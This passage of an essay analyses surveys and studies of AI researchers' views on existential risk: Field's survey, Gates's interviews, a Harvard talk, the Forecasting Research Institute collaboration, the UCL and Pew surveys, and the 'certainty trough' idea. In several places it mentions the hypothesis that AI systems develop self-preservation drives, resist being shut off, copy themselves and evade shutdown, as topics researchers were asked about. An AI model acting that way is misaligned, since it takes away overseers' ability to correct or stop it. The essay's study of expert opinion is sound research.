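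A few safety researchers could account for most of it. Field puts them at 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten of 111. However, the published occupation percentages fit a total of 86 respondents, which would mean eight safety researchers. Their average ratings are also all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

Suppose that these seven rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence at 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, while everyone else averaged about 1, and that among everyone else, knowing the term was unrelated to concern. The correlation across the whole sample would still be about −0.2, close to the figure Field reports, because the seven are so far from the others on both measures. The paper gives no correlation without the safety researchers, so readers can't tell from it whether the link exists among other machine-learning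 researchers.

Another of Field's comparisons holds up a little better. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, since their average score was 1.29. If all seven were in the better-informed group, which had roughly 20 to 25 members, removing them would raise its figure from 15% to between 20% and 25%. That is still well below 41%, but it would represent only three or four people in a group of fewer than 20.

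Knowing a term is also different from knowing the idea behind it. The statement "Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs" closely matches the idea of instrumental convergence, and 51% of respondents agreed with it, although 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely to agree than academics and industry staff. Respondents unfamiliar with the term seem to have found the argument's conclusion about as plausible as the specialists did, but they were much more likely to think the overall danger is overstated.

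Similarly, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field treats this as a sign that the sceptics don't really reject the premises of safety research. But 63% of respondents hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence", so at least 40% must have agreed without knowing it well.

The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. If expertise explained the disagreement, it would have to be expertise in the safety literature, and the people who know that literature best are mostly those who chose to work on safety.

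#### The 21% figure

More than 37% of the AI experts in Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence, not 21% as stated in the abstract. The 21% are those who said they knew the term well or knew a fair amount about it. A table in the paper puts the share who had never heard of it, or had only heard of it, at 63%. The other 37% therefore knew at least a little about it, and some of the 63% had heard of it too.

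The paper makes the same mistake with coherent extrapolated volition. It says that only 8% of respondents had heard of the term, but 23% knew at least a little about it. The correction makes the gap in knowledge look less extreme, but it doesn't overturn the finding that many machine-learning researchers don't know the safety literature, because most respondents were still unfamiliar with both terms.

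#### What the readings changed

Field's randomly assigned readings offer a cleaner test than the correlations. One of the three warnings was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, on how hard it is to give machines the right goals. Another was Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mainly about technologies other than AI. The third was part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which vividly describes very rapid progress in the near future. The magazine article, from *Wired*, was about a technique for blocking malicious uses of AI.

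Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. The readings had no significant effect on opinions, which counts against the idea that researchers are calm simply because nobody has shown them a good summary of the safety arguments. However, with only about 22 people per reading, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Some of the written comments support the same conclusion, because they come from respondents who had understood an argument and rejected it. One complained that a reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to predicting the future by extending a trend line.

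### Putting the arguments to researchers in person

A few minutes of reading is a weak test. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Field's nine statements came from a subset of these interviews.

The interviewer put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 researchers who responded to it, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and 55 of the 91 who responded accepted it at some point.

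These counts are generous because they include anyone who called an argument valid even once. At least 18 people called the argument about designers' intentions valid at one point and invalid at another. Accepting an argument also doesn't mean expecting a catastrophe. Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about people misusing AI, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

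#### Whether prior knowledge mattered

About 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 40 or so who had heard of alignment, about 25 (somewhat more than 60%) accepted the argument about designers' intentions, compared with 30 of the roughly 57 who hadn't (a little over half). A gap of ten percentage points between groups of this size could be chance. If it is real, it is much too small to explain why researchers disagree, since both groups were divided over the argument.

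People who accepted both arguments had noticeably higher h-indices than those who didn't. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have each been cited at least 20 times.) Those who accepted both also tended to work at higher-ranked universities, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 academics. This fits an expertise account in which stronger researchers are more open to the case for risk. But the analysis tested many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of tests, so some correlations probably arose by chance. And the far larger AI Impacts survey found that estimates of extreme risk hardly varied with citations. Academics and industry researchers differed little.

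Differences between subfields were larger. More than half of the interviewees in computer vision and in natural language processing rejected the argument about designers' intentions, compared with fewer than a third in reinforcement learning and fewer than a fifth of those working on privacy, fairness, robustness and similar topics. Reinforcement learning trains systems by rewarding them, so its researchers often see a system earn its reward in a way nobody wanted. Their openness to the argument may reflect that experience, a kind of knowledge that Field's list of terms doesn't measure.

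The subfield results are shaky, though, because most groups had fewer than 20 members and the results depended on how the analysts classified people. The share of deep learning researchers who rejected the argument was 55% when researchers described their own field, but 35% when the analysts classified them by the interests listed on their websites and academic profiles.

#### What lasted

Five to six months later, 82 of the 86 interviewees contacted for a follow-up replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it led them to do something new in their work. A long conversation seems to have more effect than a short reading, but interviewees weren't asked which way their beliefs had changed. People who had rejected the argument about designers' intentions were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had accepted it. They may have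 accepted it later, or the conversation may have given them better reasons to reject it.

The interviewees were probably more receptive than researchers in general. Gates has said that the response rate was very low and that this biased the sample towards "friendly" people. Such people may be more willing to tell an interviewer that an argument is valid. However, the invitation didn't mention AI safety, which would have limited self-selection by people already worried about it, and *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* notes that participants were paid. The interviews took place before ChatGPT, when 22% of the participants thought humanity would never build AI able to do all current jobs, so the shares who accepted each argument could be quite different now.

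### Newcomers and experts at a public talk

A more recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed people in a general audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes.

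The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The change depended on how much people had previously heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
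|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers raised their risk estimates a lot after the talk, which supports the idea that hearing the arguments makes people more worried. The others changed their estimates less. Before the talk, familiarity had no significant relationship with perceived risk. This counts against the explanation that the more familiar people changed less because they had already heard the case and adjusted their views, since they should then have started with higher estimates. After the talk, the people who knew least gave the highest estimates.

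The effect of a first encounter may fade, or later reading may supply counterarguments. Newcomers who choose to spend an evening at a talk with this title may also be unusually worried already, which would hide a real link between knowledge and concern in the wider population. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience selected itself and may have felt pressure to report more concern after hearing the speaker. The study had no comparison group or follow-up. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, and the "experts" were self-described, so the results are better evidence about persuasion than about AI researchers.

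### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, gave people far more time. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

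Over eight weeks, the sceptical and concerned participants read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

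| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the concerned group and the sceptics shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Among the sceptics, about as many lowered their forecasts as raised them.

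The sceptics and the concerned group could each summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. Both groups also expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking.

The concerned and sceptical participants disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. The best test the participants could find was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI systems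 had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and evading shutdown. They expected the result to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

People can study the case for AI risk for 80 hours, describe it accurately and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. This is the best evidence against the simplest version of the claim that people are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. Some of the sceptics didn't find such figures reassuring, and one remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If asked how concerned they were, they might have answered more like the concerned group than their forecasts suggest.

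The project can't show how an ordinary researcher would respond, though. The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already defended very low forecasts in an earlier tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in that tournament didn't materially move either side. People with settled views are harder to move than people who have never considered the question. The superforecasters also lacked specialist knowledge of AI, so a defender of the expertise account could say they had learned the arguments without the background needed to judge them.

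That reply works less well for specialists who disagree with one another. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI that does AI research could improve itself at an ever faster rate. Most were academics or current or former employees of frontier AI companies, and the interviewers recruited many of them through papers or workshops on closely related subjects. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the group disagreed about timing and regulation, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

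### Knowledge or selection

Knowing the safety arguments goes with concern most clearly among people who work on AI risk for a living. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees how likely they thought human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nobody in this group gave less than 5%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

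The question covered all causes, so these figures include risks other than AI. But they are far above the median answers of 5% to 10% that AI researchers gave in 2023 when asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI.

One reading is that these people know more. They have spent years on a question that most machine-learning researchers consider only occasionally, and they have heard the common objections many times. On most technical subjects, we would give their view extra weight.

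The other possible explanation is selection, since few people make a career of preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely. Suppose 100 of a field's 1,000 researchers are very worried about AI. If 10% of the worried and 1% of the others move into safety work, 10 of the 19 safety specialists will be very worried, compared with a tenth of the original field, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. Summit invitations add another filter. When a critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, one organiser accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk.

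Both readings can be true, because some people presumably learned the arguments, found them convincing, and then joined the field. But people who studied the same arguments and found them weak mostly went back to other work, so surveys of safety researchers miss them. The views of those who stayed therefore make the arguments look more convincing than they are to the whole group of people who have studied them, even if every member of the field joined for good reasons.

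Selection probably explains most of the gap in concern between safety researchers and their colleagues. Familiarity made at most a small difference among the people Gates interviewed, and the link in Field's survey may depend on seven people, most of them from a fellowship they had chosen to join. The forecasting project shows that people can know the arguments in detail and still have very little concern. The Harvard talk and the long interviews suggest that hearing the arguments changes some minds, so knowledge may also contribute, at least at first.

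A better test would follow people who learned the arguments without seeking them out, such as students on a compulsory course. A safety fellowship could also survey its applicants and compare those it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Both groups would have been worried enough to apply, so if the accepted applicants were more worried a few years later, their time in the field would be a likely cause.

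## The University College London survey and the claim that closeness brings doubt

Some sociologists argue that people who build a technology are less sure of it than those who manage, buy or promote it, because the builders have usually seen it fail. A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2024 and concluded that the answers support this idea. If that is right, a researcher's distance from the technology affects their opinion of it, regardless of what they have read about its risks.

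### The certainty trough

MacKenzie based the certainty trough on his research into the guidance systems of American nuclear missiles, published in 1990 as *Inventing Accuracy*. Nobody had fired these missiles in a nuclear war, so estimates of their accuracy depended on tests and calculations. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the curve starts high among the makers, dips among the users and rises again among outsiders. MacKenzie wrote in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that it is too simple to expect the people closest to such a technology to trust it most.

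According to *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003), people like the engineers who designed and tested the missiles' guidance systems are cautious because they have seen how much a laboratory result depends on circumstances. Managers, officials and other users received the accuracy figures without that experience, so they had less reason to question them.

Outsiders had different grounds for doubting the missiles' accuracy, and hawks and doves could share the same doubt. Barry Goldwater, who ran for president in 1964 and wanted more spending on bombers, made accuracy a campaign issue, according to *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's blog post. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare quote MacKenzie's remark that people also used doubts about accuracy to argue for cancelling the MX missile and for a more dovish defence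 policy.

The objection in the blog post is that the graph's horizontal axis measures more than one thing. Goldwater was further from the engineers than a missile programme's managers were, but he also preferred a rival weapon. On this reading, the trough combines two of the common explanations for disagreement about AI. Distance explains the difference between makers and users, while political or financial interests explain much of the difference between users and outsiders.

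Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, made the simpler claim that "distance lends enchantment". In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, he explained that scientific work looks more decisive the further you are from it. Collins and MacKenzie both expect makers to be less certain than users, but they differ about people further out. Collins expects certainty to keep growing with distance, while MacKenzie expects some outsiders to doubt as much as the makers do.

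### How the trough fared in other fields

Brown and Michael tested the idea on xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They interviewed researchers, surgeons and policy specialists, and held focus groups with the public. The people closest to the research were generally the most uncertain about its future, as MacKenzie would predict. They were also wary of similar promises about stem cells, but some people further from the laboratory thought stem cells would succeed where animal organs had disappointed.

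However, the same scientists could sound very sure when they were raising money. Brown and Michael argue that a scientist acting as an entrepreneur becomes a user of their own research, and so moves from the doubtful end of the curve into the trough. This makes their confidence fit the model, but if every confident maker counts as a user, no confident maker can be evidence against the model. A simpler reading is that what a scientist says depends partly on the audience, even when their distance from the work stays the same.

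Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019 for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*. They feared that hype would harm their research by leading people to expect or dread more than it could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win over investors and secure funds.

In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Myanna Lahsen identified a more basic problem with the trough. She observed and interviewed climate modellers, who build computer simulations that project how emissions could change the climate, and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with. The models' makers and users were hard to tell apart, partly because people at several sites contribute to the models. The makers were also sometimes worse than users at identifying their models' shortcomings.

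Some of the complaints came from meteorologists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado who wanted to check the models. *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on a blog critical of climate science, quotes Lahsen's report that these meteorologists accused the modellers of a "fortress mentality". She also heard one group of modellers joke about a button that would blow up a satellite when its data disagreed with their results. Lahsen took such jokes as a possible sign that modellers recognised their attachment to their models, though joking about a bias is also a way to limit it.

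Not every climate scientist fits her account. Katharine Hayhoe, then at Texas Tech University, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype* that "the more you know about models, the less you trust them." Years of work on a model can expose its flaws and also make its builder fond of it, and which effect is stronger probably varies from person to person. So we can't tell from closeness alone whether an AI researcher is too confident or suitably doubtful.

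### Who answered the UCL survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues collected the names of people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Unlike the AI Impacts team, they offered no payment.

The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the final data contain 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited. AI Impacts presumably got its figure of 4% for the same survey from this last number.

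About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23% in industry, government or the public sector. The sample included scientists and engineers from other fields who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study AI, so it was broader than "AI researchers" suggests. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to take part. They did not publish a comparison of respondents with non-respondents like the one AI Impacts carried out, so it is hard to say which way this affected the results.

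On the survey's main attitude question, 54% of respondents said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said that the two are about equal and 9% said that the risks are greater (Tech Brew, 2025). O'Donovan and colleagues combine the first two groups and report that 87% think the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. This makes opinion sound more favourable than it was, because it includes the 33% who saw no net benefit. Even so, respondents who saw more benefits outnumbered those who saw more risks by six to one.

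### A main worry is not a probability

The survey's best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which drew 3,718 answers. The team tried sorting them with software, found the results unhelpful and then sorted them by hand, giving each answer up to three labels. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says she did most of this work and that it involved subjective judgement.

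| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

About 126 people named existential risk and about 149 named alignment and control. Smaller shares named "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment, meaning a loss of human agency or purpose (1.0%). The five shares add up to 12%. The share whose main worry was losing control of advanced AI must be lower than that, because some answers had more than one label and others were not about catastrophe. It is probably higher than the 3.4% who named existential risk, because some people who fear losing control would describe that fear in words that a coder would label differently.

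O'Donovan and colleagues call the result a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The survey found that few researchers put extinction first, but it didn't measure how likely they think extinction is. The team deliberately didn't ask, objecting that requests for forecasts treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace and colleagues, who ran the AI Impacts surveys, think familiarity with AI puts researchers in a good position to make educated guesses.

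A researcher's main worry is weak evidence of how likely they think it is. The table below illustrates this with a hypothetical researcher's views. The third column scores how bad each outcome would be, with misinformation set at 1.

| Outcome | Chance | Badness | Chance × badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation distorts elections | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Mass unemployment | 40% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Human extinction | 5% | 20 | 1.0 |

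With the same probabilities, the researcher could name misinformation as the most likely harm, unemployment as the one with the largest expected damage, or extinction as the worst possible. Raising the chance of extinction to 10% would double its expected damage to 2.0, making it the largest, but a researcher who names the most likely harm would still say misinformation. If every researcher in a field answered this way, they could all put the chance of extinction at 10% and none would name it.

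In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. For a rough calculation for the field, suppose that 1,000 researchers answered both surveys in the same proportions. Of these, 380 would put the chance at 10% or more, but only 34 would name existential risk as their main worry. Even if all 34 were among the 380, the other 346 (91%) would have named something else. So would 94% of the 580 who gave at least 5%. Counting all five related categories, with no overlap, would raise the number of worried researchers from 34 to 120, still less than a third of the 380.

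This calculation contains no contradiction, but it doesn't prove that the UCL respondents would have given such probabilities, since the two teams surveyed different people a year apart.

The UCL survey also shows directly how far an open question can understate concern. Another question let respondents choose any number of possible harms from a list. Tech Brew reports that 77% chose misinformation, but only 8.8% named it as their main worry. Similarly, 65% chose the use of personal data without consent, while 4.0% named privacy. About 9 to 16 times as many people picked these harms from the list as named them first. If existential risk followed the same pattern, 3.4% naming it first would correspond to roughly 30% to 55% regarding it as a real concern. This range is an illustration, not an estimate, because there is no strong reason to expect the same ratio for such a different kind of harm.

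The 3.4% figure suggests that few respondents thought AI would probably kill everyone, since anyone who did would presumably have mentioned it. A researcher who weighed harms by expected damage, and considered extinction thousands of times worse than mass unemployment, would name extinction even if they put its chance at only 1%. So either very few researchers think this way when they answer a survey, or many of them put the chance close to zero. The answers to an open question can't show which is true.

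### Company and university researchers

Company researchers differed from the rest on a few questions. They were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%) and somewhat more likely to name jobs (9% against 7%). Almost none named environmental harm, compared with 2% of researchers in universities and research organisations.

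The gap over hype is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper gives a p-value of 0.00002, meaning a gap this large would be extremely rare if the groups agreed. It gives the same p-value for two unrelated comparisons, which looks like a copying error, but a rough recalculation from the rounded percentages still gives a probability well under 1%. The smaller gap over jobs could more easily be due to chance, because the team had about 50 categories to compare, and a few would differ by a couple of points through luck.

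Karanam says that the share of researchers naming existential risk was consistent between academia and industry, though she gives no separate figures. If company researchers made up a fifth of those who answered, about 25 of them would have named it. With so few, the true shares could differ by a percentage point or more without the difference showing up in the survey. The result therefore rules out a large effect of working for a company on this worry, but there could still be a modest one.

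Similar shares of academics and industry researchers also thought that most people don't understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. On training data, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers said that companies should use only material whose creators had given explicit permission. The small gap is a little surprising if incentives shape opinion, because such a rule would cost AI companies a great deal. But it would cost most individual employees much less, and many of the industry researchers in the sample may not have worked for companies that train large models.

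Whether respondents thought AGI was inevitable predicted their main worries better than their employer did. Of all respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who agreed and 1% of those who disagreed, while hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

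### Whether the survey measured distance or doubt

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment" in AI, and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. To test this, they would have needed to measure both distance and uncertainty and compare the two.

The question that came closest to measuring distance asked how much a respondent's job involved AI. Three-quarters said "mostly", a fifth "somewhat", and only 32 people "not at all". The paper compares people's worries by gender, sector, optimism, belief that AGI is inevitable, and belief that public concern comes from ignorance, but not by their answers to this question.

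Sector is a poor substitute for distance in MacKenzie's sense, which means distance from the production of knowledge rather than from deployment. A university researcher who invents training methods is a maker in his sense but may be far from any product. A biologist at the same university who runs somebody else's model is a user, yet the survey counts both as academics. Company staff include a similar mix of makers and users.

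The team did not ask respondents how sure they were of anything. The paper emphasises the variety of their worries, but the 3,718 answers could have come from people who were each completely certain about a different danger. A quarter of respondents chose "neither" on whether AGI is inevitable. This may reflect uncertainty, but they may also have found the term "AGI" too vague, since the team did not define it.

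The team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), called for attention to the views of "those closest to the technology", meaning AI researchers in general. In their 2026 paper, O'Donovan and colleagues compared some of the researchers' answers with those from British opinion polls. In a 2023 poll by the Office for National Statistics, 28% of the public thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers. On another question in that poll, 36% of the public saw no way that AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

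These figures count against the idea that distance brings enchantment, if enchantment means a favourable opinion, because the British public was much less favourable than the researchers. There is also weak evidence against the idea if enchantment means certainty. Asked about the use of public text and images to train AI, 25% of the public said they didn't know, compared with 5% of the researchers. Many people may never have thought about training data, though, so their answer may reflect unfamiliarity more than doubt about the technology.

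A defender of the trough could explain the public's negative answers by placing them among MacKenzie's outsiders, at the far end of the curve. But the trough's distinctive prediction is that people one step away from the research should be surer than the makers. For AI, these would be executives, investors, corporate customers and perhaps the engineers who build products on other companies' models. The survey had no separate sample of any of them. O'Donovan and colleagues contrast their respondents with the few technology leaders and prominent scientists who dominate public debate, but that group includes people such as Hinton, who helped to invent the technology and is far from enthusiastic about it.

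The two clearest differences between sectors don't settle the matter either. Company researchers are more concerned about hype, which looks like the doubt of people who see a technology's limits every day. They also more often think the public worries too much, which looks like the confidence of people inside the trough. But the two opinions are compatible, because someone who thinks AI is less capable than its promoters claim has less reason to fear that it will take over.

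The missile case is an imperfect guide to optimism about AI. An engineer who doubted a missile's accuracy doubted that it would do its job. A researcher who doubts that AI will become very powerful may expect both fewer benefits and fewer catastrophes than one who is sure it will. Even a well-measured certainty trough would therefore show who is confident in AI's abilities, but not who expects those abilities to have good results.

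## Surveys that add gender, politics and views on slowing down

If company and university researchers differ in gender or politics, those differences could produce a gap in optimism that looks like an effect of the job. Two surveys published in 2025 measured such characteristics in people who work on AI. Other surveys have asked researchers whether AI development should slow down, which is a separate question from whether they expect it to go well.

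### The Pew survey of AI experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 1,013 AI experts living in the United States with 5,410 American adults. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed both groups in the second half of 2024 for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation.

The team found experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024 and looking up their email addresses. Respondents had to confirm that they lived in the United States and that their work or research related to AI. Some of the conferences were about business, policy, social science or ethics, so an "expert" could be a lawyer or sociologist who has never trained a model. Nobody has a reliable count of AI experts to weight such a sample against, and McClain and colleagues say the results represent only the people who answered.

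| Answer | US adults | All experts | Male experts | Female experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% | 63% | 36% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% | 53% | 30% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% | 81% | 64% |

These are all attitude questions, so the answers don't show how likely the experts think a catastrophe is.

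Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women were optimistic on the 20-year question, a gap of 27 percentage points. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about a quarter of the experts were women. With roughly 750 men and 260 women, chance would rarely shift the gap by more than 7 points either way. The gap is much wider than the differences between company and university researchers in the AI Impacts and UCL surveys, though those surveys asked different questions.

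Men in the general public are also more likely than women to expect a positive effect, by 22% to 12%. The gap in percentage points is smaller than among the experts, but in both groups men are nearly twice as likely as women to hold this view. Expertise in AI therefore doesn't seem to bring men's and women's opinions closer.

#### How much of the expert–public gap is a gender gap

Experts are 39 points more likely than the public to expect a positive effect, partly because a large majority of them are men. If half the experts had been women, and each gender had answered as it did, about 50% of experts would have expected a positive effect instead of 56%. The gap would have been about 33 points, so the gender imbalance accounts for roughly a sixth of it. Female experts were more positive than men in the general public (36% against 22%).

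The other five-sixths may not be due to expertise. Experts are probably better educated and better paid than the average American, and people who expected little good from AI were less likely to go into the field.

#### Why female experts are less positive

The 64% of female experts in the Pew survey who didn't expect a positive effect aren't necessarily pessimistic, since they include any who expected good and bad to balance or weren't sure. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, women gave lower probabilities than men to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. If the same is true of the women in the Pew survey, many of them may expect AI to have a smaller effect, good or bad, than men do.

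Women who work in AI may also expect it to serve some people badly. McClain and colleagues found that 75% of all the experts thought AI's designers did at least a fairly good job of considering men's points of view, but only 44% said the same of women's. In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that almost all researchers agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, and that women agreed significantly more strongly.

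The gender gap may also partly reflect differences between specialities. If women were more likely to have presented at the conferences on ethics or policy, and people at those conferences were less positive whatever their gender, the survey would show a gender gap that came from speciality. This is plausible because researchers in different subfields responded very differently to arguments about risk in Gates's interviews. Comparing men and women who attended the same conferences would test this explanation.

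Simple self-interest explains the answers poorly, because many experts expected AI to benefit them personally without expecting it to benefit the United States. This was true of at least 28% of the women, since 64% expected a personal benefit and only 36% expected a national one, and of at least 18% of the men. However, the survey asked about benefit in general rather than salaries or shares, so it provides little evidence about people with a lot of money at stake.

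### Trust in companies

Where the experts worked predicted their opinions of AI companies. Among those at colleges or universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. This is the main difference between the two sectors that McClain and colleagues highlight, and it concerns trust in companies rather than the outlook for the next 20 years.

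Company experts' extra confidence is specific to the kind of organisation that employs them. They had about as much confidence in the government as university experts did, and they should have had more if they were simply more trusting people.

Incentives could explain this pattern, since people tend to think well of an industry that pays them. Knowledge could also explain it, if company staff have seen safeguards that outsiders haven't, and so could selection, because people who distrust AI companies are less likely to join one. Academics may have their own reasons to think badly of companies, since they compete with them for staff and attention. Still, two in five company experts had little confidence in companies. One of them told the interviewers that companies give responsibility too little weight when deciding what to build and how fast to release it.

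The 21-point gap is also much larger than any gap the AI Impacts survey found between industry and academia on long-run outcomes. Where people work may affect whom they trust with AI more than what they expect AI to do. This is tentative because the two surveys had different samples, but it would explain why some studies find a clear effect of employer and others find almost none.

### How a gender gap can look like a company gap

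Suppose that 85% of a company sample are men, compared with 70% of a university sample. Suppose also that men and women at universities are as optimistic as those in the Pew survey, and that men and women at companies are each six points more optimistic.

| | Share who are men | Optimistic men | Optimistic women | All who are optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 85% | 69% | 42% | 65% |
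| Universities | 70% | 63% | 36% | 55% |

In this example, men at companies are six points more optimistic than men at universities, and the gap is the same among women. Comparing only the totals gives a gap of ten points, because companies employ proportionally more men. If we reweight the company sample so that 70% are men, its total falls to 61% and the gap shrinks to six points.

The distortion equals the difference in the share of men multiplied by the difference in opinion between men and women, so it is large only when both differences are large. Here it is 15% of 27 points, or about four points.

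This helps test whether gender could explain why university and company experts differ in their trust in companies. Overall, 55% of the experts had low confidence in companies, which suggests that around three-quarters worked at universities and a quarter at companies, leaving aside the few who worked elsewhere. In the most extreme case, every company expert would be a man, and women would make up about a third of the university experts. Even if men and women also differed by 27 points on this question, the difference in gender mix would produce a gap of about 9 points, less than half of the 21 that the survey found. The real contribution must be smaller, because companies do employ women.

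Gender can explain even less of the results in the UCL survey, where 18% of respondents were women. Company researchers in the survey were three percentage points more likely than the others to name hype as their main worry. Even if no women had named hype and none had worked for companies, the difference in gender mix would have produced only about half of that gap.

So gender strongly predicts attitudes but explains little of the gaps between employers. Gender and other differences, such as age or speciality, could still each add a few points in the same direction. Researchers could adjust for most of these at once using regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. This would require survey data from at least a few hundred company researchers, and it could correct only for characteristics that the survey recorded.

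### Scientists who see high risks and high benefits

In a 2025 study for the *Journal of Risk Research*, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists. They looked for groups whose opinions about risks and benefits followed the same pattern, rather than asking for one overall verdict. O'Donovan and colleagues call the study more robust than most earlier surveys of AI researchers and report that about 8% of the scientists contacted replied.

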